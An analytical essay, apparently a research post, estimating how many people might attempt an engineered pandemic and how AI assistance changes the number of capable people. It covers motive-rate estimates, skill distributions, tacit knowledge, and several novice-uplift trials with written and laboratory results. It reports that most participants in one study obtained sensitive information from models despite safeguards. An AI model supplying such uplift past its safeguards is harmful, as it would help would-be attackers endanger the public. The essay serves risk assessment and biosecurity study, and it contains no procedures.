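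The third estimate starts with the number of Americans who hold misanthropic, apocalyptic or extreme environmentalist beliefs. Nobody has counted them, so Righetti estimates their number by comparing the size of their online communities with those of mainstream movements whose real numbers are known. He then assumes that 2% to 8% of believers hold an extreme version, allowing for a possibly higher share in these groups. To estimate the chance that an extremist acts, he looks at jihadist and far-right extremists in the United States. He finds yearly rates from about one in 6,000, if joining a foreign group is included, to one in 650,000, if only killings are counted. Finally, he assumes that 10% to 50% of those who act would try to cause a pandemic.

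Multiplying so many uncertain numbers gives a very wide range. The median is 0.1 attempts a year among 210 million people of working age, or 0.0005 per million. The mean is 0.46 a year, or about 0.002 per million, because a few combinations of high values pull it up. The mean is the right figure for calculating an expected count. Righetti treats the calculation as a lower bound because it covers only three ideologies and leaves out people who act without one.

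The fourth estimate comes from a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. They estimated what proportion of various groups would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to create an epidemic weapon to kill more than 10,000 people. Two respondents' answers implied one person in a thousand. At that rate, the roughly 150,000 biologists with laboratory doctorates in Righetti's model would alone make 150 serious attempts in a year. Righetti suspects that some respondents misread the question. People also find it hard to tell one in 100,000 from one in 100 million when they have seen neither, so he is right to give these answers little weight.

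With the assassination figure corrected, the first three kinds of evidence agree much more closely than the table suggests, with most central values between 0.0005 and 0.01 per million per year. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Aum appears in more than one count and Righetti made most of the judgements himself. In his appendix, he settles on an overall rate of 0.001 per million, a thirtieth of the 0.03 his model uses for science and engineering graduates.

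The choice of population also matters. Applying 0.01 per million to all 8 billion people would imply 80 serious attempts a year, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite records of only about one biological crime and one act of bioterrorism a year, including hoaxes and threats. The more plausible explanation is that a rate estimated for graduates doesn't apply to everyone, since few people would spend a month on a project they have no idea how to begin. A less plausible one is that nearly all attempts go undetected.

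### Why surveys can't measure it

It might seem simpler to ask people. But a survey can't measure a trait that one person in a million has. Suppose 1% of respondents say yes to a question about wanting mass death because they are careless, confused or joking. In a million responses, that is 10,000 false positives and one true one:

share of yes answers that are genuine = 1 / (1 + 10,000) ≈ 0.01%

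A larger sample doesn't help, because the false answers increase along with the true ones. Most of the yes answers would be genuine only if the survey's error rate were below one in a million. Asking three questions could bring the rate down to about that level (1% cubed) if each had a 1% error rate and the errors were independent. But someone who endorses human extinction as a joke will probably do so all three times. Righetti expects joke answers to be a particular problem for fringe beliefs, and the share of joke answers may differ from one belief to another, so even comparisons between groups could mislead.

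Surveys about more common attitudes have the same problem in a milder form. For his far-right comparison, Righetti uses a survey by Westwood and colleagues (2022) on whether political murder is justified. He takes the share who think it is to be 2%, after an adjustment for inattentive respondents. If the true share were two in a million, no attention check would be accurate enough to find it, because the check would have to remove all but one in 10,000 of those answers.

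Even if everyone answered honestly, a survey of opinions would be very little help in estimating how many people would spend a month preparing an attack. Righetti applies the 2% to the most right-wing tenth of working-age Americans and gets about 450,000 people who think political murder is justified. Far-right extremists committed about 0.7 killings a year over the five decades he uses, so the people who hold this view outnumber the killings in an average year by hundreds of thousands to one.

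### Why the rate may be lower than it looks

Most terrorists don't try to kill as many people as possible. Many want a political concession or attention for a cause, and Righetti notes that bombings and assassinations can serve those goals far more easily. Indiscriminate weapons also threaten the attackers' own side. He reports that al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person, which suggests that even groups willing to kill thousands may not want an epidemic.

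Difficulty puts people off too. Lone actors usually choose simpler plots than groups do, and al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan for the September 2001 attacks because of its scale and complexity. To someone choosing between ways to kill many people, the harder one usually looks worse. Righetti compares a weapon that would take a year to build and has a 1% chance of working with one that would take three months and has a 20% chance. The second offers 80 times the chance of success per month of effort. Most people who want mass death and think practically will therefore use a simpler weapon, so far fewer people would attempt the most destructive kind of attack than want many deaths.

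Broad trends in violence are less informative. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) mentions some evidence that people are becoming less violent on average. But the average can fall without any change in the most extreme one in a million people.

### Why it may be higher

Official records leave out many plots. Local police in the United States don't have to report ideologically motivated crimes they stop, and the authorities may prefer to keep some cases quiet. A person who gives up after a month may never come to anyone's attention. Righetti notes that public records show about 0.3 incidents a year involving one toxin in the United States this century. Some of the specialists he spoke to felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

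If the same were true of epidemic weapons, the estimate of 0.01 per million would rise to 0.3. This correction is probably too large, because plots with a simpler weapon are likely to be more common and Righetti's 0.01 already partly allows for missing cases. The specialists' view is also an impression, not a count. Government agencies with access to unpublished cases could improve on it, and Righetti thinks they have more ways than outside researchers to reduce the uncertainty about motive.

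Concern for their own side is less likely to restrain lone actors, who have fewer allies to protect, or followers of ideologies that make indiscriminate killing the goal. Kallenborn and Ackerman quote the Finnish activist Pentti Linkola, who said he would sacrifice himself without hesitation by pressing a button if it meant that millions would die. A group called RISE wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small number of its own followers. These examples show that such ideas exist, but Linkola's remark about pressing a button is little evidence of how many of his readers would do the work needed to cause mass death.

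The rate can also change. *Who shapes global risk* suggests, based on research on British voters, that feelings of threat may push more people towards extreme beliefs. Publicity may also inspire imitators.

The preference for simpler weapons could also reverse. It keeps the recorded motive rate low because the most destructive attacks have been so hard. Some of the people who now choose bombs or guns would presumably switch if a more destructive attack took three months instead of a year. The recorded rate therefore partly reflects difficulty, and multiplying it by a growing number of capable people assumes that making these attacks easier won't lead more of the people who want mass death to attempt them.

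## How many people could do it, and how does the number grow when skills spread?

The number of capable people can change much faster than the number of motivated ones. On a scale that ranks everyone in the world by relevant ability, the difficulty threshold is the point above which a person could carry out the attack if they tried. The number of capable people grows when training moves people up the scale, or when better tools and simpler procedures lower the threshold.

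How much the number grows depends on how ability is distributed. The usual first guess is a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which most people are near the average and numbers fall off quickly towards the extremes. Standard deviations measure distance from the average, and about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation. The table applies this curve to 8 billion people, assuming that one person in a million is motivated and that motive is independent of ability.

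| Threshold (standard deviations above average) | Share who are capable | Capable population | Expected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,300 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 250,000 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 11 million | 11 |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 180 million | 180 |

Lowering the threshold from four standard deviations to three multiplies the capable population by 43, and lowering it from three to two multiplies it by 17. The expected number of people who are both motivated and capable reaches one at a threshold of about 3.7. The estimate is therefore sensitive to small errors in the threshold. An analyst who puts it at four when it is really 3.5 will undercount capable people by a factor of seven.

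The bell curve is also an assumption, because ability of this kind has no natural unit and an analyst can stretch any ranking to fit one. Anyone who says that a tool lowers the threshold from four standard deviations to three is claiming that one person in 740 can now do what only one in 32,000 could do before. Only evidence about people using the tool can support that claim.

### When ability doesn't follow a bell curve

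Specialist skills are concentrated in people who have trained for them. Suppose the world has a million specialists whose average ability is four standard deviations above everyone else's, with the same spread. If the threshold is five standard deviations above everyone else's average, about 161,000 people are capable, nearly all of them specialists. The simple bell curve gives 2,300. Lowering the threshold to four raises the total less than fivefold, to about 750,000. Lowering the threshold to three raises the total another fifteenfold, to nearly 12 million, because many untrained people now meet it.

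So the capable population may grow slowly while a skill spreads among specialists and then much faster. Esvelt's forecast of tens of thousands of capable people concerned those with the most training, whereas the more recent worry about AI is mostly about people with less.

Righetti divides the population in a similar way. He estimates that about 20% of biologists with laboratory doctorates could complete the laboratory work in his scenario, compared with 1% of science and engineering graduates and 0.05% to 0.1% of everyone else with enough money. Because the graduates outnumber the biologists by about 130 to one, doubling their success rate would add about 200,000 capable people, while doubling the biologists' rate would add about 30,000. These rates are very uncertain, with ranges of 5% to 50% for biologists and 0.1% to 4% for graduates.

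A single scale also fails when the act requires several separate skills. Suppose it takes three, and only one person in a hundred has each. If the skills are independent, one person in a million has all three, or 8,000 people worldwide. If the same people have all three, the number is 80 million. A tool that makes one of the skills unnecessary would raise the 8,000 a hundredfold, to 800,000, but it wouldn't change the 80 million, because in that case anyone who lacks one skill lacks the others too.

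Real skills are somewhere in between. Reviewers of Righetti's report pointed out that people who succeed at difficult laboratory work are probably unusually able or determined, and so more likely than average to overcome practical obstacles outside the laboratory. He raised his estimates of their chance of doing so, but did not model the correlation formally. Many of the experts he interviewed described several imperfect barriers and rejected the idea that a single hard step blocks every attempt. If they are right, a tool that weakens two barriers can have a much larger effect than a tool that weakens one.

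People who each have one of the needed skills can form a team, but groups that share the motive are probably much rarer than individuals who have it.

### How long people keep trying

A person who falls short today may succeed after a year of practice, so the number of capable people depends on how long people are willing to try. Righetti estimates that the number still trying roughly halves each time the required effort doubles, falling to 32% of the original group after three months, 16% after six and 8% after twelve.

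He bases the curve on terrorist case studies, a survey of experts and forecasters, and research on how lone attackers prepare. The case studies suggest more persistence than his curve does (46% to 58% reached three months). The median survey answers are 35% at three months, slightly above his curve, and 5% at a year, slightly below it. As a rough check, he looked at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. He applies one curve to everyone, although he acknowledges that specialists may persist longer because they have better reason to expect success.

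Combining the curve with the survey's median success rates for science and engineering graduates gives the following:

| How long they keep trying | Share of those who start | Chance of laboratory success | Successes per 10,000 starters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 68% | Taken as zero | 0 |
| 3 to 6 months | 16% | 0.8% | 13 |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 3.5% | 28 |
| 12 months or more | 8% | 7% | 56 |

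The total is about 97 successes per 10,000, close to Righetti's 1%. More than half of the successes come from the 8% who persist for at least a year.

If a tool doubled the speed at which people learn, three months of work would achieve what six months used to. Everyone who would have quit at six months would get as far as a person who used to persist for a year, and the total would rise to about 194 per 10,000. Doubling everyone's chance of success at each duration would have the same effect, as long as the share of people who persist halves each time the required effort doubles. A tool that shortened a one-year project to three months would raise the share of people who stay to the end from 8% to 32%, even if no individual step became easier.

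So help that takes a year to work reaches few people. Righetti concludes that AI would have to make novices succeed within three to six months to raise their overall success rate much, and he considers that a demanding standard. The curve might shift, though, because some people presumably quit when they are getting nowhere, and a tool that lets them see progress could keep them going.

### Can people learn the skills from text?

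The main dispute about capability is about tacit knowledge, skill that people learn through practice and find hard to write down. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, publishing more information or giving everyone an AI system that can explain that information will add few capable people.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of biological weapons programmes, is the best-known defender of this view. As George Mason University (2024) summarises her argument, knowledge is a greater barrier than materials, and even a thorough understanding of civilian biology doesn't easily turn into weapons expertise. Scientists learn much of what they know from one another, which a person working alone can't do. She also argues that new technologies, including AI, don't remove the barrier, because each new tool creates problems that take new expertise to solve. Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Sonia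 Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* adds that organisational difficulties have hampered both states and terrorist groups.

*Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) makes a related criticism of the "de-skilling" story, in which biology becomes steadily easier until outsiders can misuse it, calling it a set of myths that biologists and policymakers repeat. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* explains why the story is awkward for biologists. Those who promise to turn biology into a form of engineering are promising to make tacit knowledge unnecessary, which would also make it easier for outsiders to misuse biology. If they admit that tacit knowledge still matters, both the threat and their achievement look smaller. Their claims about how easy biology has become are therefore poor evidence for or against the de-skilling story.

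In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite, among other examples, a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself enough difficult chemistry to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes acquire practical skills alone. It doesn't show how often people fail, and success in chemistry may not carry over to biology.

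Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) object in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and weeks without it, and can learn to follow a procedure reliably or recognise common failures in weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only the basic skills, which are widespread. American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022, and about 7,500 students enter an international biological engineering competition each year.

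These numbers show that many people can learn basic laboratory skills when somebody teaches them, but they are weaker evidence about people working alone and in secret. Jia and colleagues' timetable also suggests that success would not be easy if anything went wrong. On Righetti's curve, 92% of those who start would quit within a year, so nearly all novices would still fail at an attack that required them to diagnose unfamiliar failures. The two sides disagree mainly about which skills an attacker can do without, and that can't be determined from learning times.

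Righetti found the same split in his interviews. Some experts thought even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their own specialism, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources. He notes that many tacit-knowledge arguments rely on cases from the 1980s and 1990s, and that procedures have since become simpler.

### What happens when novices use AI

Experiments can test part of this dispute by measuring uplift, which is how much a tool raises a person's chance of success compared with what was already available. The comparison group therefore usually has the internet. The results depend heavily on whether the task is written or hands-on.

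In written tests the uplift is large. Anthropic ran several controlled trials, described in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had the internet, and the other also had a version of Anthropic's model Claude without its safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans. People using the Claude 4 models scored much higher and made substantially fewer errors that would have ruined the plan. A similar experiment in 2023 found no significant difference, which Anthropic attributes to weaker models. Anthropic was testing its own product, but it has no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate this ability.

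Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, used eight sets of computer-based problems to test 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison, but had much longer than the experts' 15 to 30 minutes per question. Only ten people, none with a science background, did most of the written tests. The AI systems often did better alone than when novices used them, so the assisted scores partly measured how well people passed on the AI's answers.

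The laboratory results look very different. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, including Righetti as a senior author, recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to AI and 76 to have only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks in a fully equipped laboratory. They knew the goal of each task but had to work out the methods and materials themselves. The AI models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off.

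Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the much lower rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could have missed a real effect.

Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given that interval, AI may have no effect or even make success less likely, but a fourfold gain like the one in the written tests is unlikely. The group with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. On one core task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. Because the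 researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

The statistical model that gives a ratio of 1.4 per task puts the ratio for the core sequence at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so the per-task ratio does not imply a gain of almost three over three tasks in a row. A ratio measured on a task that one novice in 15 can complete also does not apply unchanged to a much harder one. On a bell curve, raising a 6.6% success rate by a factor of 1.32 is like lowering the threshold by about 0.15 standard deviations. If only one person in 32,000 is capable, the same shift would increase the capable population by about 85%. Modest uplift on moderately hard tasks could therefore mean more uplift on very hard ones, if AI helps with both to the same extent.

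### Why written plans and laboratory work give different answers

The difficulty of the manual work doesn't explain the gap by itself, so something else must have reduced the gain from AI. If planning and manual work were independent steps, and AI made people four times as likely to succeed at the first, it would make them four times as likely to succeed at both, however hard the second was.

One possible explanation is that a longer trial gives people with only the internet time to make up part of the AI group's early lead. They may not find the answer in a two-day test, but in eight weeks they can keep searching, watch demonstrations and try again. Participants with AI asked for their first materials sooner, but they did not ask for the right ones more often. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

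Graders also judge a plan by how it reads, not by whether it works in a laboratory. A novice may have no way of recognising that a confident answer is wrong. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, another of the trial's authors, said that the models often produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Knowing what to ask also takes skill. Experts write most test questions in precise technical language, while a person at a laboratory bench may know only that something has failed. Over the trial's eight weeks, the AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them.

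*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and AI conversations, focusing on one task that began with a choice participants could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis implied that 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly and only 12 of them had succeeded, which suggested that manual skill was the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had started their last attempt with choices that could have worked, so the success rate at the manual stage could be as high as 41%, about twice what the original figures implied.

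This weakens the case that tacit knowledge was the barrier in that task, since much of the failure came from bad advice about a question that could be answered on paper. But the 29 who chose correctly were probably more capable than the others, so 41% may be too high for the whole group. Two earlier findings also weaken the case for tacit knowledge as a barrier. In a 2024 pilot with eight people, Anthropic saw no uplift from AI, but everyone did surprisingly well at basic laboratory work, including those with only the internet. And in Hong and colleagues' trial, more than half of the people without AI succeeded at a task the researchers had expected to depend heavily on hands-on teaching.

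The evidence so far suggests that novices can pick up basic manual skills on their own more often than the tacit-knowledge argument implies, but that very few can complete a long sequence of tasks in a couple of months. Even fewer could probably do so in real conditions, because most participants were university students, half of them in biology-related fields, and they had a working laboratory and no need for secrecy. They also didn't have to get materials or join the tasks into one project. On the other hand, 39 four-hour sessions come to about four weeks of full-time work, roughly the minimum Righetti counts as an attempt, and people who persisted for a year would do better.

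*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, also distinguishes describing a task from performing it. It counts uplift as real only when an AI system makes an inexperienced person competent in practical skills. By that standard, the planning trials show that people have better information, which is necessary for capability if information was what they lacked.

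### Newer models, and how fast skills spread

The models in Hong and colleagues' trial are now more than a year old, and the evidence about their successors is mostly indirect. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials to find greater uplift. That is reasonable for steps where wrong advice was the obstacle, but they tested the models' answers, not people using them. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) also tests models without human users, on 100 routine problems in interpreting laboratory data. Better scores on these problems would remove one source of bad advice, but they would not show that a novice could follow the models' advice successfully.

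The overall risk would not rise in proportion to the uplift. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. This smaller increase would make sense if much of the existing risk comes from accidents or from people who are already capable, because helping novices doesn't change those risks.

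The argument about diffusion depends on how quickly the capable population grows. If 80,000 people are capable today and the number doubles every year, it will pass a million in under four years. If it doubles every five years, that will take about 18 years. Universities add trained people steadily, but too slowly to double the number every year. AI could add capable people much faster. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialisms. Anthropic says that Claude went from below expert level to comfortably above it on a similar test within a year.

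Those are growth rates for test scores, and Hong and colleagues' results show that scores can be a poor predictor of what people achieve. To measure how fast the capable population grows, researchers would need to repeat the same laboratory trial with successive generations of models, because a single trial gives only the level at one point in time.

The spread of skills also depends on who can use the best models without restrictions. Developers run closed models on their own computers, where they can refuse requests, watch for misuse and withdraw access. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, and its developer can't take it back. The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight one matching it. During this lag, safeguards on closed models can keep the newest abilities away from people who would misuse them.

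The lag between closed and open models delays growth in the number of capable people but doesn't limit it. Suppose the number of people the best available model could make capable doubles every year. With a six-month lag, open models could make about 70% as many people capable as the best closed models, and with a one-year lag, half as many. Either way, open models reach the closed models' present level once the lag has passed, so the lag's value depends on what governments and developers do in that time. The relevant lag is in how much practical help models give novices, which may be longer or shorter than the lag in test scores.

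The lag of open models behind closed ones gives no protection if the closed models provide the same help. In Zhang and colleagues' study, which used mostly closed models from 2025, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the sensitive information they needed despite the safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions that year, so the figure may not apply to their current models.

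## Are the capable more or less likely to be motivated?

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that people who could carry out a mass-casualty attack want to do so exactly as often as everyone else. Dropping that assumption adds one factor to the formula:

overlap = population × share capable × share motivated × relative motive rate

The last factor is the share of capable people who have the motive, divided by the share of the whole population who have it. It equals one when motive and capability are independent.

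### Why a tiny correlation matters

A correlation coefficient is zero when two traits are unrelated and positive when they tend to occur together. If a share m of the population is motivated and a share c is capable, the share of people who are both is

m × c + correlation × √(m(1 − m) × c(1 − c))

Suppose one person in a million is motivated and one in 10,000 is capable. The product m × c is one in 10 billion, or 0.8 people among 8 billion. The square root is about one in 100,000, so a correlation of only 0.001 adds one in 100 million, a hundred times the product. The expected overlap rises from 0.8 people to about 81.

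A correlation of 0.001 would be negligible in most fields, but it matters here because both traits are so rare that chance seldom brings them together. Even a slight tendency for them to coincide produces far more cases than chance does. In this example, the relative motive rate is 101. No survey could detect the correlation, since a sample of 100 million people would contain on average only one person with both traits, compared with 0.01 if the traits were independent.

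A negative correlation can't change the overlap nearly as much as a positive one, because the overlap can't fall below zero. In this example, the most negative correlation possible is about −0.00001, which would reduce the overlap from 0.8 people to zero. The most positive is about 0.1, which would mean that all 8,000 motivated people are capable. The coefficient therefore describes a negative relation between such rare traits poorly, and the relative motive rate is much easier to interpret.

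### What happens as the skill spreads

Once everyone is capable, the relative motive rate must be one, because the capable group is the whole population. The rate can't exceed one divided by the share of people who are capable, so when half are capable it can be at most two. It has no similar lower limit until almost everyone is capable. In principle, the rate could stay near zero while the skill spread to 99% of people, if nearly all the motivated people were in the remaining 1%. That would be strange, but it could happen if they lacked the patience to learn even an easy skill.

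The table shows how experts' motives affect growth in the number of people who are both motivated and capable. At first 80,000 experts are capable, and then the skill spreads to 8 million people. One person in a million is motivated in the general population, and the newly capable people are motivated at the same rate.

| Experts' relative motive rate | Expected overlap with experts only | Expected overlap after the skill spreads | Growth |
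|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.008 | 7.9 | About 1,000-fold |
| 1 | 0.08 | 8.0 | 100-fold |
| 10 | 0.8 | 8.7 | 11-fold |

The capable population grows a hundredfold in every row. The overlap grows faster than that if experts start out less motivated than other people, and more slowly if they start out more motivated. But the final overlap is nearly the same in all three rows, because the newcomers outnumber the experts by about a hundred to one. Experts' motives therefore matter much more for estimating today's risk than for estimating the risk once a skill is widespread.

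### The case that experts are less motivated

In January 2026, Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that ability and motive may be negatively correlated. He reasons that someone able to cause a pandemic is probably highly educated, resourceful and disciplined, with a promising career and a lot to lose. Such a person would need pure malice, an intense grievance or instability to want to kill a huge number of people at great personal risk. He thinks AI would break the correlation by giving a disturbed loner an expert's ability without years of disciplined training.

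Amodei heads a company that sells AI systems, which gives him a reason to play down their dangers. But he also favours legislation on AI, and worries that competitors could save money by dropping safeguards like those Anthropic pays for. A rule that bound everyone could therefore help his company, which may give him a reason to overstate the dangers. These interests don't show that he is wrong, but his claims need evidence beyond his authority.

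His evidence is mostly that people with both traits are rare and make huge news when they appear. But experts are rare too. In Righetti's model, biologists with laboratory doctorates are only about one in 1,500 of the people with enough education or money to count as potential attackers. If they held the motive at the ordinary rate, they would make up the same small share of attackers. Righetti's main count of past biological cases has just 13 entries, so it would probably include no experts whether they held the motive at the ordinary rate or a tenth of it.

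The correlation may also weaken more slowly than Amodei implies. He writes that models without safeguards are probably approaching the point where they could help someone with a science or engineering degree in a field other than biology through the whole process. Like experts, these graduates tend to have careers and discipline. If the first 8 million people to gain the skill were as reluctant as the experts in the table's first row, the overlap would be 0.8 people instead of 7.9. It would catch up with the higher estimate only when models could also help people with little education or patience.

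### The objection Amodei calls the best

Amodei thinks the best of several objections is that attackers may not use AI even if it could in principle help them, a point he has rarely seen raised. Many of the unskilled people who would gain the most are disturbed, and their behaviour is hard to predict. A biological attack might not appeal to them, since it could infect the attacker, doesn't fit the military-style fantasies of many violent people, and is hard to direct at chosen victims. It might also take months, even with help, and most disturbed people may lack the patience.

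He replies that this is "very flimsy protection". Disturbed people's motives can change for any reason or none, and attackers have already used AI systems in other kinds of attack. Ideological terrorists are often willing to prepare for a long time, as the September 2001 hijackers did. Advances in biology may make attacks more selective, which could attract people who would reject an indiscriminate one. And a very rare motive "only has to materialize once". He would bet against an attack happening immediately after it becomes widely possible, but thinks the risk is serious when added up over millions of people and a few years.

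The reply about ideological terrorists answers the point about patience, but it also weakens Amodei's premise. If some disciplined people are willing to spend years preparing a mass killing, then disciplined people are more likely to have the motive than he suggests.

Whether the total risk is serious depends on the rate of successful attacks per capable person. If 10 million people are capable for five years, or 50 million person-years, a 10% chance of at least one successful attack would require about 0.002 successes per million capable people per year. Righetti's lowest rate of attempts, 0.01 per million, multiplied by his 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic, gives that figure. With the overall rate of 0.001 per million from his appendix and the same 20%, the chance over five years would be only about 1%. Amodei's conclusion is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the fact that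 the motive need only appear once, because a sufficiently rare motive might not appear for centuries.

### The case that experts are more likely to try

Righetti assumes the opposite. In his baseline, biologists with laboratory doctorates make attempts at ten times the rate of science and engineering graduates and thirty times the rate of everyone else. His rounded inputs imply a relative motive rate of roughly five to seven, meaning capable people are that many times as likely as the average person to make an attempt.

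One reason, which came up in Righetti's interviews with experts, is that biologists may be more aware that such an attack is possible. But awareness alone may not matter much. Righetti cites research suggesting that the COVID-19 pandemic, which made everyone aware of what a virus can do, didn't make ISIS or al-Qaeda noticeably more interested in biological weapons, though he adds that lone actors may respond differently.

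Feasibility is a better reason to think the capable are more likely to be motivated. Righetti notes that people who are more likely to succeed may be more likely to try, so an expert may start a project that would seem hopeless to a novice who wants the result just as much. Experts also have better access to laboratories and a legitimate reason to work in them. That mainly affects whether they would succeed, so it belongs in the estimate of the capable population rather than in the motive rate.

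The tenfold gap between biologists and graduates is Righetti's own judgement. The experts and forecasters whose answers he largely discounts thought biologists were orders of magnitude more likely than other people to make an attempt.

Righetti and Amodei could both be right, because Amodei is describing who wants mass death and Righetti is estimating who would work towards it for at least a month. Suppose experts are a fifth as likely as non-experts to want mass death. Suppose also that half of the experts who want it would attempt it, compared with one in a hundred of the non-experts who want it, most of whom know they would fail. Experts would then make attempts at ten times the rate of non-experts. If AI convinced the non-experts who want mass death that they could succeed, and half of them tried, the non-experts' rate would rise fiftyfold, to five times the experts' rate.

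This combination implies more danger than either view alone, because the spread of the skill would increase both the number of capable people and the share of people who try.

In his scenario of strong AI assistance, Righetti allows for this effect by doubling the rate of attempts among graduates and less trained people. If feasibility explains most of the gap in attempt rates between groups, doubling is too little. His graduates' chance of success in the laboratory rises from 1% to 11%, more than halfway to the biologists' baseline of 20%. If attempts rose with the chance of success along a smooth curve through his baseline figures for the two groups, graduates would make about six times as many attempts. A smaller rise would make sense if biologists differ from graduates mainly in awareness, or if few potential attackers noticed that their chances had improved.

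Even with the doubling, the relative motive rate in his model falls to about two, because most of the newly capable people come from groups that make fewer attempts. The risk in his scenario therefore grows about sevenfold while the capable population grows elevenfold.

### What one expert suspect can show

Amodei writes that Bruce Ivins, an American biodefence researcher, "seems to have orchestrated" a series of biological attacks in 2001, while Righetti mentions him only as a suspect. If Ivins was responsible, at least one biodefence specialist had both the skill and the will to carry out a biological attack.

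The rate can't be estimated precisely from a single case. If there were about 150,000 biologists with laboratory doctorates throughout the past 30 years, they would account for 4.5 million person-years. One attack in that time is a rate of about 0.2 per million per year, close to Righetti's 0.3. But a single attack is compatible with any true rate from about 0.006 to 1.2 per million. That range extends from below Righetti's estimate for graduates, which is 0.01 per million based on past cases, to more than a hundred times that estimate.

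The estimate is also biased upwards, because biologists were singled out after one of them became a suspect. And the case may not count as an attempt at mass killing. Amodei points out that the 2001 attacks didn't use a contagious agent. He attributes that to a lack of ability, but it could also mean that the attacker never wanted an epidemic.

Ivins's guilt has a limited effect on the estimate. Even if he was innocent and there were no other cases among these biologists, a rate of 0.3 attacks per million person-years would still be plausible, because it gives a 26% chance of no attacks in 4.5 million person-years.

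### How educated are terrorists?

There is much more evidence about people who joined violent political groups. It bears on the relative motive rate because of a simple identity:

relative motive rate = share of motivated people who are capable ÷ share of all people who are capable

If half of all motivated people had some skill and only a tenth of the population did, skilled people would be five times as likely as the average person to be motivated. Researchers can't list all motivated people, but they can compare the education of known members of violent groups with that of the population.

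*Education, Poverty and Terrorism* (Krueger and Malečková, 2003) compares 129 fighters from the Lebanese group Hezbollah who died between 1982 and 1994 with the Lebanese population. Of the 78 fighters whose education was known, 47% had at least some secondary schooling, compared with 38% of Lebanese people of similar age, a ratio of about 1.2. The fighters were also slightly less likely to be poor, though that difference could be due to chance.

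Krueger and Malečková call the findings suggestive, not definitive. Their data came from Hezbollah's own newspaper, and most of the fighters were attacking military posts or doing other work that not everyone would call terrorism. The link with education was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for region. But they found similar patterns elsewhere. They cite a study by Claude Berrebi showing that Palestinian suicide bombers were much more likely than other Palestinians to have finished high school and attended college. Their own list of 27 Israeli extremists from the early 1980s includes engineers, teachers and a chemist.

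The effect is larger for technical education. *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?* (Gambetta and Hertog, 2009) covers 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. At least 49% had been in higher education, at a time when enrolment in Arab countries was around 12%. Of the 178 whose subject was known, 44% had studied engineering, compared with about 18% of male students in the same countries. Even if nobody with missing information was an engineer, engineers would make up 19% of the group, compared with about 3.5% of working men in those countries.

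These figures would be very hard to explain if skilled people were always much less likely to join violent groups. But they aren't a relative motive rate for people who could cause a catastrophe. Secondary education is so common that the ratio would be only 2.6 even if every Hezbollah fighter had it. Engineering is rarer, but it isn't the relevant skill in most scenarios of catastrophic misuse. People who had studied medicine, science and similar subjects made up 13% of the 178, not much more than their share of male students in Egypt and Jordan (around 10%).

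The motive is also different, because most members of these groups were fighting for territory or political power, and many would have rejected an attack that killed their own side.

### Why engineers?

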